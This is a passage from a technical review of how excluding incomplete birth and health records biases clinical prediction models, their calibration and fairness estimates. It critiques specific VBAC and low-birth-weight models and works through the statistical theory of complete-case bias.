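I doubt their suggestion that the gap may be random when only one of the father's details is missing. This group had the highest stillbirth rate, almost four times that of records with both details. A stillbirth could easily be the reason a form was left half finished, in which case the gap would not be random.

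*Association of missing paternal demographics on infant birth certificates*, a study of 200,258 Massachusetts children with data from 1980 to 2008, found no paternal details for 6.0% of them. After adjustment, those babies still weighed about 70 grams less, and their mothers had 4.4 times the odds of having smoked during pregnancy. The modest difference in weight suggests that missing paternal details carry some information beyond the recorded facts, which a model trained without these births cannot learn.

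Local law affects what it means when the father's details are missing from a birth record. According to *The Effect of Prenatal Stress, Proxied by Marital and Paternity Status*, Polish law in the period it covers presumed that a married woman's husband was the father, so only unmarried mothers' records could lack the father's details. The study uses their absence as a sign that the mother had little support from a partner. That inference is less reliable in the United States. *Both parents matter* mentions other possible reasons for missing details, including emergency admissions, staff errors, and state public assistance rules that discourage parents from naming the father.

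### Filters on hospital databases

Staff fill in a birth certificate once, but a hospital database grows with every visit, so how complete a person's record is depends partly on how often they seek care. *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records*, by Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed study of how filters affect such databases. They applied 19 common filters to about 12 million patients in four databases: those of the Cedars-Sinai hospitals in Los Angeles and Columbia University's medical center in New York, the UK Biobank, and All of Us, a US research program that deliberately recruits underrepresented groups.

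Each filter keeps patients who meet one condition, such as having a recorded diagnosis, a recorded address or at least a year of observations. Acitores Cortina and colleagues applied the filters one at a time and compared each racial group with white patients. At Cedars-Sinai, for example, there were 373,130 Black and 1,992,336 white patients, so Black patients made up 15.8% of the two groups together. If a filter removed the same share of each group, Black patients would still make up about 15.8% of those left. A binomial test gives the probability that chance would produce a difference as large as the one observed, corrected for the number of tests.

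Black patients at Cedars-Sinai lost significantly more records than white patients under 16 of the 19 filters. At Columbia, American Indian and Alaska Native patients were the worst-affected group with a known race, losing significantly more records than white patients under 18 of the filters. In the UK Biobank, where 94% of participants are white, every other group lost more records than the white group.

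A count of significant results shows how consistent the pattern is but not how large it is. With millions of patients, almost any difference is statistically significant. If a filter left a million Black and white patients and lowered the Black share from 15.8% to 15.6%, the drop would be highly significant but would hardly change the racial makeup of a model's training data.

All of Us was the exception: most groups there followed much the same pattern under each filter. Acitores Cortina and colleagues take this as evidence that a database can be both diverse and complete. Careful recruitment may well help, but most groups in All of Us still lost significantly more than white participants under the same filters. The filters on length of observation also gave odd results there. Requiring one week of observation kept 56% of patients at Cedars-Sinai but only 1.8% in All of Us, probably more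 because of how the program stores dates than because of who its participants are.

The study's design limits its usefulness for research on birth records. Six of the 19 filters are age bands, such as 65 or older, and another keeps only patients who are still alive. A racial difference under any of these seven may only mean that one group is younger. Acitores Cortina and colleagues also tested each filter separately, whereas a real study would combine several and could lose far more patients.

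A bigger problem is that race was unknown for 36% of patients at Cedars-Sinai and 60% at Columbia. Under most filters, these patients lost more records than any group whose race was known. Nobody can tell how many of them were Black or Hispanic, so the true racial differences could be larger or smaller than the measured ones. The researchers did not train a model on the filtered data, and they name disease prediction as a subject for future work. Their results show who leaves the analytic sample, but not whether predictions then get worse for those people.

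Acitores Cortina and colleagues point out that a hospital record may contain little because the patient is healthy and rarely needs a doctor, or because the patient is sick but can't get to see one. Filtering for complete records may therefore favor both people in poorer health and people with better access to care. Birth certificates avoid part of this problem because healthy women have to fill in the same form as everyone else.

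### Ethnicity in English health records

In English primary care, sicker patients have more complete ethnicity records. Andrews, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency, completeness and external validity of ethnicity recording in NHS primary care*, examined the records of 25 million patients in OpenSAFELY, a secure research platform. General practices had recorded an ethnicity for 78.2% of these patients. The rate was at least 4 percentage points higher among patients with dementia, diabetes, high blood pressure or a learning disability, who see doctors more often and so have more chances to be asked. It was also higher for women (79.8%) than for men (76.5%).

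Excluding patients with no recorded ethnicity would leave too many chronically ill patients in the sample, and a model of their illnesses would probably start from too high a rate. In the birth records, by contrast, deleting incomplete records made the outcomes look rarer than they were. In England, recording varied by only 1.2 percentage points between richer and poorer areas, but it varied considerably from one practice to another.

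Which ethnic groups are underrepresented depends on who kept the record. Shiekh, Williams and Axson (2025), in *Development of an algorithm for ethnicity recording in cohorts*, compared the ethnic mix of 54 million patients in another English database with the 2021 census. When they used only general practice records, the white share was too low and the Asian and Black shares were too high. When they used only hospital admission records, the white share was too high and the Asian and Black shares were too low. Combining all the sources brought the white share to 81.9%, close to the census figure of 81.1%, but still left the ethnicity of 21% of patients unknown.

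Adding a second source helped more in OpenSAFELY, where hospital data raised the share of patients with a known ethnicity to 92.5%. But the two sources often disagreed about patients of mixed ethnicity. Among patients with an ethnicity in both, the sources matched for 96.9% of those whom general practices had recorded as white but only 34.8% of those recorded as mixed. So for many patients of mixed ethnicity, the group in which an audit counts them depends on which record the researcher uses first.

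## Published prediction models trained on filtered birth records

Mothers and babies with incomplete birth certificates often have worse outcomes, so anyone who uses a prediction model needs to know how many of them its developers excluded. Medical papers often show this in a cohort flowchart, which starts with every record in the source, counts the exclusions and ends with the analytic sample. Several recent models of birth outcomes were built after excluding large numbers of women, and the papers rarely describe the excluded women.

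### Vaginal birth after cesarean

Anand (2025), in *Predicting VBAC Outcomes from U.S. Natality Data*, trained three models on 2017–2023 US birth records to estimate the chance that a woman who tries labor after a cesarean will deliver vaginally. The models are intended for counseling during pregnancy, including in community clinics with few resources.

| Step | Births removed | Births left |
|---|---|---|
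| All records, 2017 to 2023 | – | 25,994,734 |
| Keep single births to women with one or two earlier cesareans who tried labor | 25,256,492 | 738,242 |
| Remove records with any of 47 predictors missing or "not stated" | 95,213 | 643,029 |

The last step removed 12.9% of the women who had tried labor. Anand did not fill in the gaps, reasoning that the sample was large enough to drop these records without losing statistical power, the ability to detect a real relationship despite random noise. That is correct, but a large sample reduces only random error. If the deleted women differ from the others, the resulting error stays the same size however many records are left.

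Of the 643,029 women in the paper's final sample, 73.6% delivered vaginally, and with that many records the margin of error is about 0.1 percentage points. Suppose only 64% of the women whose records were deleted delivered vaginally. The true rate for all the women who tried labor would then be 72.3%, so the estimate would be 1.2 points too high, more than ten times the margin of error. Another seven years of data would narrow the margin of error but would not reduce the overestimate.

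Anand's three models used more records than the most widely used VBAC calculator but did not rank women better. That calculator, which Grobman and colleagues published in 2007, was based on 7,660 patients at 19 academic centers and had an AUC of about 0.75. Anand's models had AUCs of 0.709 (logistic regression), 0.727 (XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees) and 0.729 (a neural network). The comparison is rough because the two sets of patients differ. Anand attributes the shortfall against other clinical models partly to information missing from birth certificates, such as how labor was progressing.

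**Losses before the last step.** Blank fields may have caused more than the 95,213 deletions. One box in the flowchart combines women who did not try labor with women whose delivery method was unknown, so it doesn't show how many of the 25 million exclusions at that step were due to missing data. The field for trial of labor applies only to cesarean births, because a woman who delivers vaginally after a cesarean has by definition tried labor. A blank there can remove only failed attempts, which would make the success rate in the sample too high. The size of this effect depends on how often hospitals leave the field blank for women with an earlier cesarean.

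The filter required values for all 47 predictors, but Anand then dropped those that largely duplicated others, and the neural network and XGBoost used only 29. The filter therefore probably excluded some women for a blank in a field that the finished models do not use. The number may be small, since closely related fields tend to be blank together. Dropping the duplicates before filtering would have kept these women in the sample with no drawback.

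The predictors also include total weight gain, which a clinic would not know early in pregnancy. Leaving it out of a model meant for early counseling could have kept more women in the dataset.

Anand states that no imputation took place, but later describes filling in missing values for the logistic regression, using the median for numbers and the most common value for categories. A dataset with no blanks would not need this. The neural network's test set had 94,603 successful attempts and 34,003 failed ones, which together make up a fifth of the 643,029 filtered records, after rounding. XGBoost's test set had the same number of successful attempts, so both models used the filtered records. Anand gives no such counts for the logistic regression, and the description of imputation may be left over from an earlier version of the code.

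A second discrepancy may indicate the outcomes of the women whose records were deleted. A table comparing women who delivered vaginally with those who had a repeat cesarean includes 727,430 women, but the surrounding text describes 643,029. If Anand compiled the table before deleting the incomplete records, subtracting the final sample's counts from the table's gives the outcomes of the women who were in the table but not in the final sample.

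| | Vaginal births | Repeat cesareans | Vaginal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in the comparison table | 534,359 | 193,071 | 73.5% |
| Women in the final sample | 473,016 | 170,013 | 73.6% |
| Difference | 61,343 | 23,058 | 72.7% |

This inference is shaky because the table's total is also 10,812 short of the 738,242 women who tried labor. If it is right, the filter hardly changed the overall success rate, and the 64% in the example above was far too pessimistic. The filter could still have had a larger effect within groups, for example by removing more women with a low chance of success in one group and more with a high chance in another.

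Anand's filter probably did not delete all of California's records, though it would have if the code treated blank marital status as missing. Anand lists marital status among the features, and NCHS has withheld it for births in California since 2017. California accounts for 11% of all births. If it had the same share of the women who tried labor, deleting its records would have removed about 81,000, leaving only about 14,000 deletions for the rest of the country, or 2% of its records. Kosko and colleagues lost 3.8% of records outside California while requiring only seven facts, and Anand required 47.

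California may therefore have stayed in the sample, perhaps because the code treated the blank as its own category. It could also have been dropped, if women there try labor after a cesarean much less often than women elsewhere. The paper doesn't make clear which happened. Anand describes the source as CDC's WONDER tool, but WONDER returns only counts, so the individual records presumably came from the public-use files, which don't identify states.

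Similar reasoning applies to the father's race, which Anand names among the key variables in the data. It was blank on 18.4% of all birth records in 2024, a larger share than the filter removed in total. Either it was not among the 47 predictors, or the code kept "unknown" as a valid answer, or women who try labor after a cesarean have much more complete records than other mothers.

Anand claims that the size of the cohort gives "broad geographic, demographic, and socioeconomic generalizability". The paper has no table describing the 95,213 women it excluded, and it reports no AUC, calibration or error rate for any racial group, type of insurance or region. Its evidence for generalizability is a random test set and five-fold cross-validation, in which the model trains on four fifths of the records and predicts the rest, five times, with a different fifth held out each time. Both tests used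 only records that had passed the filter, so neither measured how well the model predicts for the excluded women.

Results by group would matter here because the models make many errors. The neural network predicted a repeat cesarean for 39,216 of the 94,603 test women who delivered vaginally, or 41%. In a clinic, such a prediction could persuade a woman to choose surgery she did not need. The error rate could be 35% in one group and 55% in another without changing the overall results. Errors in the write-up are another reason for caution. For XGBoost, the text gives the share of vaginal births correctly identified as 59%, but the counts in its results work out to 37%.

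### Low birth weight and the father's details

Dola and Valderrama (2024), in *Exploring parental factors influencing low birth weight*, wanted to include fathers, whom earlier research had often neglected. They chose 20 predictors from the 2022 natality file, including the father's age, race and education, and trained five models to distinguish babies under 2,500 grams from heavier ones. Their final sample had 2,303,722 of the file's 3,675,606 births. They had removed 37.3%, almost three times the share that Anand's filter for missing data removed.

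Blank fields account for only part of this. Dola and Valderrama also left out:

- births before 37 weeks
- twins and other multiple births
- births with a parent identified as mixed race
- babies who had died by the time of the report
- records without a 5-minute Apgar score.

Preterm births were 10.4% of births in 2022, according to NCHS's *Births in the United States, 2022*, and multiple births are about 3%. Even if no birth were both preterm and multiple, excluding these groups would explain less than 14 of the 37 percentage points. Few babies die before the hospital files the certificate, and few lack an Apgar score. Unless mixed-race parents are far more common than they seem, blank fields probably account for most of the remaining 24 points. That would fit the large share of records missing the father's race.

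#### Who stayed in the sample

Hispanic mothers had more than a quarter of US births in 2022, according to provisional CDC data reported by Tanzi (2023) in *Hispanic Birth Rate Accounts for More than 25% of Total In US*. They had 21.3% of the births in the model's sample. The table below compares the sample's three largest groups with NCHS's final counts for 2022. The second column shows what the shares would have been if Dola and Valderrama had removed only preterm births.

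| Mother | All 2022 births | Without preterm births | Model's sample | Share of group's births kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50.2% | 50.7% | 59.0% | 74% |
| Hispanic | 25.6% | 25.7% | 21.3% | 52% |
| Black | 13.9% | 13.3% | 11.6% | 52% |

The exclusions removed about a quarter of births to white mothers and about half of births to Black and Hispanic mothers. Removing preterm births accounts for about a quarter of the fall in Black mothers' share of the sample and none of the fall in Hispanic mothers' share. The preterm rate was 14.6% for Black mothers, 10.1% for Hispanic mothers and 9.4% for white mothers.

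The other deliberate exclusions are unlikely to explain the rest of the gaps. Multiple births are too few to shift the shares much. Most mixed-race mothers are outside all three rows of the table, so excluding them would tend to raise every share in it. Excluding births with a mixed-race father would have removed some births from each group, possibly in different numbers, but it would have to remove a very large number to produce these gaps.

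The remaining explanation is the blank fields. If the father's details were missing as often as in *Both parents matter*, removing those births and the preterm ones would leave about 55% of births to Black mothers and 83% of births to white mothers. The actual percentages are somewhat lower in both groups, as expected, because the filter also requires the mother's weight, height, education and prenatal care to be recorded.

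The filter may have removed Hispanic mothers' records for a different reason. NCHS fills in a missing race only for mothers, and the father's race is blank far more often than his Hispanic origin. Many Hispanic fathers, like Hispanic mothers, may therefore have given their origin but no race. If so, the filter deleted families in which the father was present and had completed most of the form. A researcher could check this by counting the records in the public file that list a Hispanic father but not his race.

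#### What the filter did to the outcome

Only about 3% of the babies in the training data had a low birth weight, compared with 8.6% of all US babies that year. Most of this difference comes from removing preterm births and twins, which Dola and Valderrama did because babies born early are usually small. A clinic can't exclude preterm births at week 20, since nobody knows then whether a pregnancy will last 37 weeks. The model therefore estimates risk for a group of women whom a clinic can identify only later.

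Removing records with missing fields probably lowered the rate of low birth weight further. Tan and colleagues found that low birth weight was more common among twins whose records lacked the father's age and race. If the same pattern holds, even weakly, for single babies born at term, the filter removed small babies more often than others. Dola and Valderrama had the birth weights of nearly all the babies they removed, so they could have directly compared the rates of low birth weight among removed and kept babies.

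The training method also raised the predicted risks. Because few babies had low birth weight, Dola and Valderrama duplicated those babies' records at random until the two classes were more evenly balanced. One of their decision trees gives a low-birth-weight rate of 68.8% for mothers who were shorter than 63 inches, weighed less than 131 pounds before pregnancy and gained less than 28 pounds. If the classes were equal in size after the duplication, the rate for such mothers in the original sample was about 7%. A clinic that read the tree's percentages as risks would greatly overestimate the risk, regardless of any effect of the missing data.

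#### Results and claims

The best of the five models, XGBoost, had an AUC of 0.734, and the average was 0.695. XGBoost identified 66% of the small babies and 68% of the others. Dola and Valderrama report performance only for the whole sample, not by race, education or mother's country of birth.

They present the results as evidence about the whole country, citing the data's "diverse populations across all 50 US states". The source file does cover every state, and the California rule did not remove that state from their sample, because marital status is not among the predictors they describe. But the father's race is blank far more often in some states than in others, so a filter that requires this field reduces some states' share of the sample.

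Their stated aim was to find the factors most strongly linked to low birth weight, rather than to build the most accurate model. The filter is still a problem for that aim, because several of their conclusions are about race. They find that Black parents have higher odds of a small baby than white parents, and suggest that nutrition, income and education explain much of the gap. Their evidence comes from the roughly half of births to Black mothers that remained after the exclusions, nearly all of which had a father on the certificate. If the excluded half had more small babies, the true gap is wider than the gap in the sample. The estimated benefit of having a father with a college degree also applies only to families for which his education was recorded.

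### Three smaller cases

**Babies born at 37 weeks.** *Construction of a Predictive Model to Determine Probability of Low Birth Weight*, a conference abstract by Kim, Huang and colleagues (2025), describes a model of low birth weight among babies born at 37 weeks, again from the 2022 natality file. They excluded records with unknown values, which left 439,251 births, but they do not report the original number. The model's AUC was 0.987, far above the 0.734 of Dola and Valderrama's best model, which used the same year's file and many of the same facts. One reason may be an extra predictor, the baby's estimated weight at 30 weeks. Birth certificates don't include ultrasound measurements, so Kim and colleagues calculated this weight from standard growth curves. If they used the birth weight to place each baby on a curve, they derived the predictor from the outcome. The model correctly identified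 95.3% of small babies and 93.3% of the others, and 93.4% of the babies it flagged were small. These three figures are consistent only if about half the babies in the test were small. At 37 weeks the real share is surely much lower. If it were 10%, only about 61% of the flagged babies would be small. Kim and colleagues nevertheless cite the large national dataset as proof that the model is widely applicable.

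Almeida, Santos and Nascimento (2026), in *Predictive modeling with machine learning for low birth weight*, used Brazil's live birth registry for the state of São Paulo from 2019 to 2023. They deleted records with missing or inconsistent entries, or with "ignored" or "not informed" as the answer, which reduced 2,677,170 births to 2,548,570, a loss of 4.8%. A loss this small limits the error in the overall rate of low birth weight. If the deleted babies had twice the rate of the others, the true rate would be 9.9% instead of the 9.5% in the sample. The error could be much larger for small groups. Only about 2,800 of the remaining births were to Indigenous mothers, so the 128,600 deleted records could have included most births to Indigenous mothers without visibly changing any total. Almeida and colleagues do not describe the deleted records or report results by race. Their best model had an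 AUC of 0.85, partly because its inputs included whether the baby was preterm, which is unknown during most of the pregnancy. They argue that São Paulo is varied enough for the findings to apply to other parts of Brazil, but they advise caution where data quality or the population is very different.

**Israel.** A registry can also avoid losing records by leaving out fields that are often blank. *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births* (Hod and Canetti, 2025) describes a dataset on single births in 2014, which Israel's Ministry of Health published in 2024. Its 165,915 records are synthetic, generated by a statistical model to resemble the real ones without revealing anyone's details. Before training the model, the team removed records that had missing values or looked implausible, which together made up less than 1.5% of the births. The loss was small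 because the ministry had chosen six relatively complete fields: month of birth, mother's age, number of births, length of pregnancy, sex and birth weight. The team considered adding the mother's population group but decided against it because too many values were missing. As a result, users can't check whether a model works equally well for different population groups. The rules for implausible records also removed every mother under 20 with more than three births and every mother under 23 with more than six. Such births are rare, but some are real, and they are probably more common in communities where women marry young.

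### Studies that kept the incomplete records

Some researchers have noticed the problem and changed their method. *Low birth weight risk prediction model*, a study at the Birhan research site in Ethiopia, found that removing even a fairly small number of women with incomplete records lowered the rate of low birth weight in the sample. The study therefore used multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with plausible values and combines the results. It concluded that the data were not missing at random, because mothers of small babies had more gaps in their records. By the usual definition, the data could still be missing at random, because birth weight was recorded. Imputation can account for this pattern if it uses birth weight to fill the gaps.

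*Weighting of risk factors for low birth weight*, a study of linked health records in Wales, excluded records for missing data only if they lacked a birth weight. The mother's weight was missing for about 15% of births, and the researchers filled in the missing values by random imputation. For other predictors, which were missing less than 10% of the time, they added an "Unknown" category. Complete-case filtering would have removed about 15% of births for the mother's weight alone.

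Researchers who delete records can still show readers what is missing. *The Effect of Maternal Race, Ethnicity, and Nativity on Macrosomia*, a study of unusually large babies born in the United States from 2011 to 2013, excluded 14 states that did not collect one of its variables or recorded it in a nonstandard way. The paper names all 14, including Georgia, Michigan, New Jersey and Virginia, so a doctor in Detroit can see that the results include no births from Michigan. The study did not build a prediction model, and it used data obtained by special request.

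## Theory: when dropping incomplete records distorts a model

The distortion from dropping incomplete records depends on whether women who had the outcome were less likely to have a complete record than otherwise similar women who did not. A filter can delete half of a group and leave its predicted risks correct, or delete 6% and make them too low. Dola and Valderrama's exclusions removed about half of births to Black mothers, and Almeida and colleagues' filter removed less than 5% of births in São Paulo, but those shares don't show which model's predictions are further from the truth.

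### The odds identity

As before, X stands for the predictors, Y for the outcome, and R = 1 means that the record is complete. Bayes' rule gives the risk among complete records with a given X:

P(Y = 1 | X, R = 1) = P(Y = 1 | X) × P(R = 1 | X, Y = 1) / P(R = 1 | X)

The chance of no outcome follows the same rule, with Y = 0 in place of Y = 1. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(R = 1 | X) and leaves the odds, meaning the chance that the outcome occurs divided by the chance that it does not:

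odds among complete records = true odds × P(R = 1 | X, Y = 1) / P(R = 1 | X, Y = 0)

A model trained only on complete records learns the odds of the outcome among those records, but a clinic needs the true odds among all women. The first equals the second multiplied by the completeness ratio, which is the probability that a record is complete for women with the outcome divided by the same probability for women without it. If the ratio is 1, dropping incomplete records leaves the estimated risk unchanged. If it is below 1, the model underestimates the risk.

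Suppose that two groups have 10,000 births each and the same true risk, 10%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Births with the outcome | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Complete records among them | 950 (95%) | 800 (80%) |
| Births without the outcome | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Complete records among them | 8,730 (97%) | 8,550 (95%) |
| Risk in the filtered data | 9.8% | 8.6% |

The completeness ratio is 0.98 in group A and 0.84 in group B, so the model understates risk much more in group B than in group A. This happens even though the filter deleted only 3.2% of group A and 6.5% of group B. If the ratios are the same at every level of risk and the clinic offers extra visits at a predicted risk of 10%, a woman in group A qualifies once her true risk reaches 10.2%, and a woman in group B once hers reaches 11.7%.

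Ratios this low occur in practice. Gould and colleagues found that blank fields were most common for babies who died within a day of birth, which is evidence that completeness can depend on the outcome. In Thornton and colleagues' national data, the filter kept 69% of stillbirths and about 92% of other births, a ratio of 0.75 before adjustment for predictors.

### Conditions for harmless deletion

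Among women with the same predictors X, dropping incomplete records leaves the risk unchanged if completeness does not depend on the outcome. Completeness can still depend heavily on race or income, as long as the model includes them. If a filter keeps 95% of white women and 50% of Black women, regardless of outcome, a correctly specified model that includes race still gives the right risks for both groups.

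Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter (2015), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression*, worked out how deleting incomplete records affects each part of a logistic regression. The model has an intercept, which sets the overall level of risk, and a coefficient for each predictor, which gives its odds ratio. The last column of the table below follows from the other two.

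| Completeness depends on | Intercept | Odds ratios | Predicted risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Predictors only | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Outcome only | Biased | Correct | Biased |
| Outcome and some of the predictors | Biased | Generally biased for those predictors, correct for the rest | Biased |

Even if the outcome affects which records are complete, researchers can often delete incomplete records and still estimate accurately how strongly smoking is linked to preterm birth. Deletion isn't safe when a clinic wants to predict a woman's risk, because the prediction also depends on the model's intercept, which deletion can bias.

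The third row of the table does not hold for low birth weight. The outcome records only whether a baby weighs less than 2,500 grams, but a baby of 900 grams is probably more likely to have a blank on the form than one of 2,400 grams. *Complete case logistic regression with a dichotomised continuous outcome* found that the odds ratios are also biased when completeness depends on the underlying measurement. The bias was very small when that link was weak, and it grew with the strength of the link and the amount of missing data.

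An outcome can't cause blanks in data collected before it occurred. In *Improving upon the efficiency of complete case analysis when covariates are MNAR*, Bartlett, Carpenter and colleagues (2014) point out that missingness is more plausibly independent of the outcome, given the predictors, if researchers measured the incomplete predictor long before the outcome. On birth certificates, the outcome could affect what gets recorded, because mothers and staff record even earlier facts, such as schooling, after the birth.

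Researchers can check whether completeness is related to the outcome after adjusting for the predictors that every record contains. Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter did this for 16,327 British flight crew, 643 of whom had no recorded body mass index. Age, sex, flying hours and type of route were related to whether body mass index was missing, but death during the follow-up was not, so dropping the incomplete records was probably safe for their analysis.

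Birth records allow the same check because the outcome is almost always recorded, but a positive result is hard to interpret. Suppose that women with little schooling often leave the education question blank and also have more babies with low birth weight. Low birth weight will then be more common in records with no education entry, even if completeness does not depend on the outcome once schooling is known. The researcher can't adjust for schooling because it is the missing field.

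The higher rates of preterm birth among deleted records therefore do not prove that deletion biased the predictions. The stillbirth figures are stronger evidence of bias, because the rate among deleted records was about five times the rate among complete ones, and few of the predictors on a birth certificate could account for a difference that large.

### Harm that remains when the condition holds

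**Misspecified models.** Suppose that women with late prenatal care have a 12% risk in group A and a 20% risk in group B, and that the model leaves group out. With 1,000 such women in each group, the average risk is 16%. If dropping incomplete records removes 5% of group A and 50% of group B, regardless of outcome, the average falls to 14.8%. The model would have underestimated group B's risk anyway, and deletion makes the error larger. Completeness is independent of the outcome within each group, but not among late-care women as a whole. The independence condition therefore has to hold given the predictors that the model actually uses.

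Including group in the model doesn't fully solve this. If the model assumes that late care has the same effect in both groups, its estimate falls between the two groups' effects, weighted toward the group with more complete records. Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter expect the added bias to be small when the model is only mildly wrong.

Deletion also leaves fewer records for estimating a group's risk. With 2,000 births and a risk of 10%, the margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points. If deletion removes half of those births, the margin rises to 1.9 points. The loss of precision hardly matters for large groups in a national file, but it does for American Indian mothers in one state, or for any combination of race, insurance and place with a few hundred births.

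The overall rate of the outcome can be the same in complete and incomplete records even when the risk factors work differently. Suppose that a fifth of women smoke and that, among those with complete records, the risk is 16% for smokers and 8% for non-smokers, an average of 9.6%. If every woman with an incomplete record has a risk of 9.6%, whether or not she smokes, the overall rates match. But a model trained on the complete records gives a smoker with an incomplete record a risk of 16%, which is far too high. Completeness depends on the outcome among smokers, so the condition strictly fails, although it appears to hold in the totals. The nuMoM2b abstract on preterm birth raised this possibility without establishing it.

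A logistic regression multiplies each predictor by its coefficient, so it has no defined output for a woman whose pre-pregnancy weight is unknown. A clinic could ask her again, substitute an average or decline to use the model, but substituting an average means using a procedure that nobody tested.

Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, used simulations and thoracic surgery data to compare ways of handling missing data at each stage of a model's life cycle. They concluded that developers should first decide whether the clinic will accept records with missing fields. If so, developers should use the same imputation method in development and testing. If every field will be required, they should use multiple imputation at both stages wherever data are missing. Many common combinations of methods gave biased estimates of performance.

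### What a filtered test set measures

Developers usually split their filtered file at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other. Both parts then have the same distortion, as do the folds in cross-validation. In the two-group example, a model that includes group predicts average risks of 9.8% and 8.6%, and outcomes occur at those same rates in the test records. The model looks calibrated for both groups, although the true risk in each is 10%.

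If the model doesn't use group as a predictor and the groups are the same size, the test is misleading in another way. The model predicts 9.2% for everyone. In the test records, 8.6% of group B had the outcome, so the developer would conclude that the model overestimates risk for group B. Recalibrating the model by group would then lower group B's predictions to 8.6%, even though 9.2% was already too low.

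Dropping incomplete records can also distort measured error rates even when every predicted risk is right. Suppose a group consists of 1,000 women with a risk of 20%, whom the model flags, and 1,000 with a risk of 5%, whom it doesn't. The model misses 50 of the 250 outcomes, a false negative rate of 20%. If 60% of the high-risk women and 90% of the others have complete records, regardless of outcome, a test set of complete records has 165 outcomes. The model misses 45 of them, so the measured false negative rate is 27%.

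Conversely, if completeness depends only on the outcome, scores have the same distribution in the test set as in the population, both among women with the outcome and among women without it. The AUC and false negative rate are then correct, but calibration is wrong.

*Comparison of methods to handle missing values in a binary index test* states that complete cases can ensure unbiased sensitivity and specificity only when data are missing completely at random. That is a sensible default, but there is an exception when missingness depends only on the outcome. *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) notes that an AUC from complete cases may be biased. The corrected estimators it reviews all assume that the recorded data explain why values are missing.

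The size of the error depends on why the data are missing. In *Analysis of Missingness Scenarios for Observational Health Data*, Zamanian, von Kleist and colleagues (2024) simulated several reasons for gaps in health records and found that the amount of bias varied with the reasons and with what the researcher was estimating.

### Bounds on fairness measured from complete records

A filtered test set may still give a range for the true difference between groups. Zhang and Long (2021), in *Assessing Fairness in the Presence of Missing Data*, offered what they describe as the first theoretical guarantees of this kind. Their measure is the *accuracy parity gap*, the absolute difference between two groups' average prediction errors:

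Δ = |E₀ − E₁|

Here E₀ and E₁ are the average errors in the smaller and the larger group across the whole target population. For a yes-or-no prediction, the average error is the share of people whom the model classifies wrongly. A researcher with only complete records calculates an estimate of Δ, possibly after giving some records more weight than others. With any chosen level of confidence, Zhang and Long's first theorem limits the error of that estimate:

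|true Δ − measured Δ| ≤ TV₀ + TV₁ + S₀ + S₁

TV₀ and TV₁ are the total variation distances for the two groups. Each is the largest difference, over all events, between an event's probability among the complete records and its probability in the full population. S₀ and S₁ are sampling terms that shrink roughly in proportion to √(log n / n), where n is the number of complete records in the group. More data does not reduce the distances, because they depend on whose records are incomplete.

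The theorem has several assumptions:

- The outcome lies between 0 and 1.
- The model comes from a family of limited complexity.
- The weights average 1 within each group and are neither zero nor unlimited.
- The average squared weight in each group is at most an eighth of its number of complete records. Unweighted data meet this easily.

Both distances are zero if each record's weight is inversely proportional to its true probability of being complete. No such weight exists for a kind of record that is never complete, such as one that lists no father when the model requires his age.

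In the two-group example, if completeness depends only on the outcome within each group, the distances are 0.2 and 1.4 percentage points, so the measured gap could be wrong by 1.6 points even with unlimited data. A useless model that predicts "no" for everyone has a true error of 10% in both groups, so the true gap is zero. The filtered records give errors of 9.8% and 8.6%, so the model appears to work better for group B.

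Researchers rarely know these distances, but without weights each is at most the share of its group's records that the filter deleted. In the live-birth data of Thornton and colleagues, the filter deleted 6.8% of births to white mothers and 9.5% of births to Black mothers. An accuracy gap measured on the remaining records could therefore be wrong by up to 16.3 percentage points, before sampling error. This worst case occurs when the model is always, or nearly always, right for the deleted women in one group and wrong for those in the other.

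Accuracy is also a poor measure for rare outcomes, since a model that predicts no baby will be small is right more than 90% of the time. Zhang and Long note that their proofs can be adapted to the false negative rate. For that measure, the relevant share is the fraction of women with the outcome whose records were deleted. In the two-group example, that share is 5% in one group and 20% in the other, so the measured gap in false negative rates could be wrong by up to 25 percentage points.

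Zhang and Long's second theorem gives a lower limit. Even with the ideal weights, the error is at least

(1/24) × √(σ₀²/n₀ + σ₁²/n₁)

with a probability of at least 7/1440, or about 0.5%. The σ² terms are the variances of the weighted errors in each group. The guaranteed probability is tiny, though in simulations the limit held far more often. The smaller group largely determines the size of the error, so adding millions of births to the larger group barely improves a comparison between the two.

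In Zhang and Long's simulation with 50,000 people per group, the upper bound placed the true gap between 0 and 25 points, and it was about 13. They consider this reasonably tight, but a range that includes both no gap and a very large one would be of little use to a clinic. They also artificially removed values from COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants in Florida, to see how far the measured gap between men and women would be from the true one.

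| Completeness depended on | Average error, unweighted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2 points |
| Recorded predictors | 1.5 points |
| The outcome and a predictor with missing values | 5.3 points |

In a brain-imaging dataset, the mechanism made much less difference. In both datasets, the error grew as the two groups became more unequal in size.

Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, give an upper bound on a model's average loss (a measure of how wrong its predictions are) in a target population that the researcher can only partly observe. They multiply the loss on each available record by two factors. The first corrects for known differences between the sample and the population, such as too few low-income patients. The second allows for the remaining causes of selection by assuming their worst possible values. In tests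 on All of Us and hospital data, the bound stayed close to the true loss.

The method assumes that the variables causing selection explain the whole link between selection and the outcome, and that every kind of person in the population has some chance of being in the sample. Both assumptions are doubtful for birth records. Length of hospital stay may cause blanks but is not in the file, and a filter on the father's age removes every woman with no father on the certificate. Liu and colleagues also bound only the overall loss, not the difference in loss between groups.

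*Beyond Internal Data* (2025) deals with a different gap, where one dataset has the model's inputs and another has the protected attribute, such as race. The method calculates the fairness measure for every joint distribution consistent with both datasets, which gives a range. In experiments on simulated and real data, it gave informative ranges and reliable estimates of the true value. California's marital status data, available only as totals, is a similar case.

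### Which patterns allow recovery

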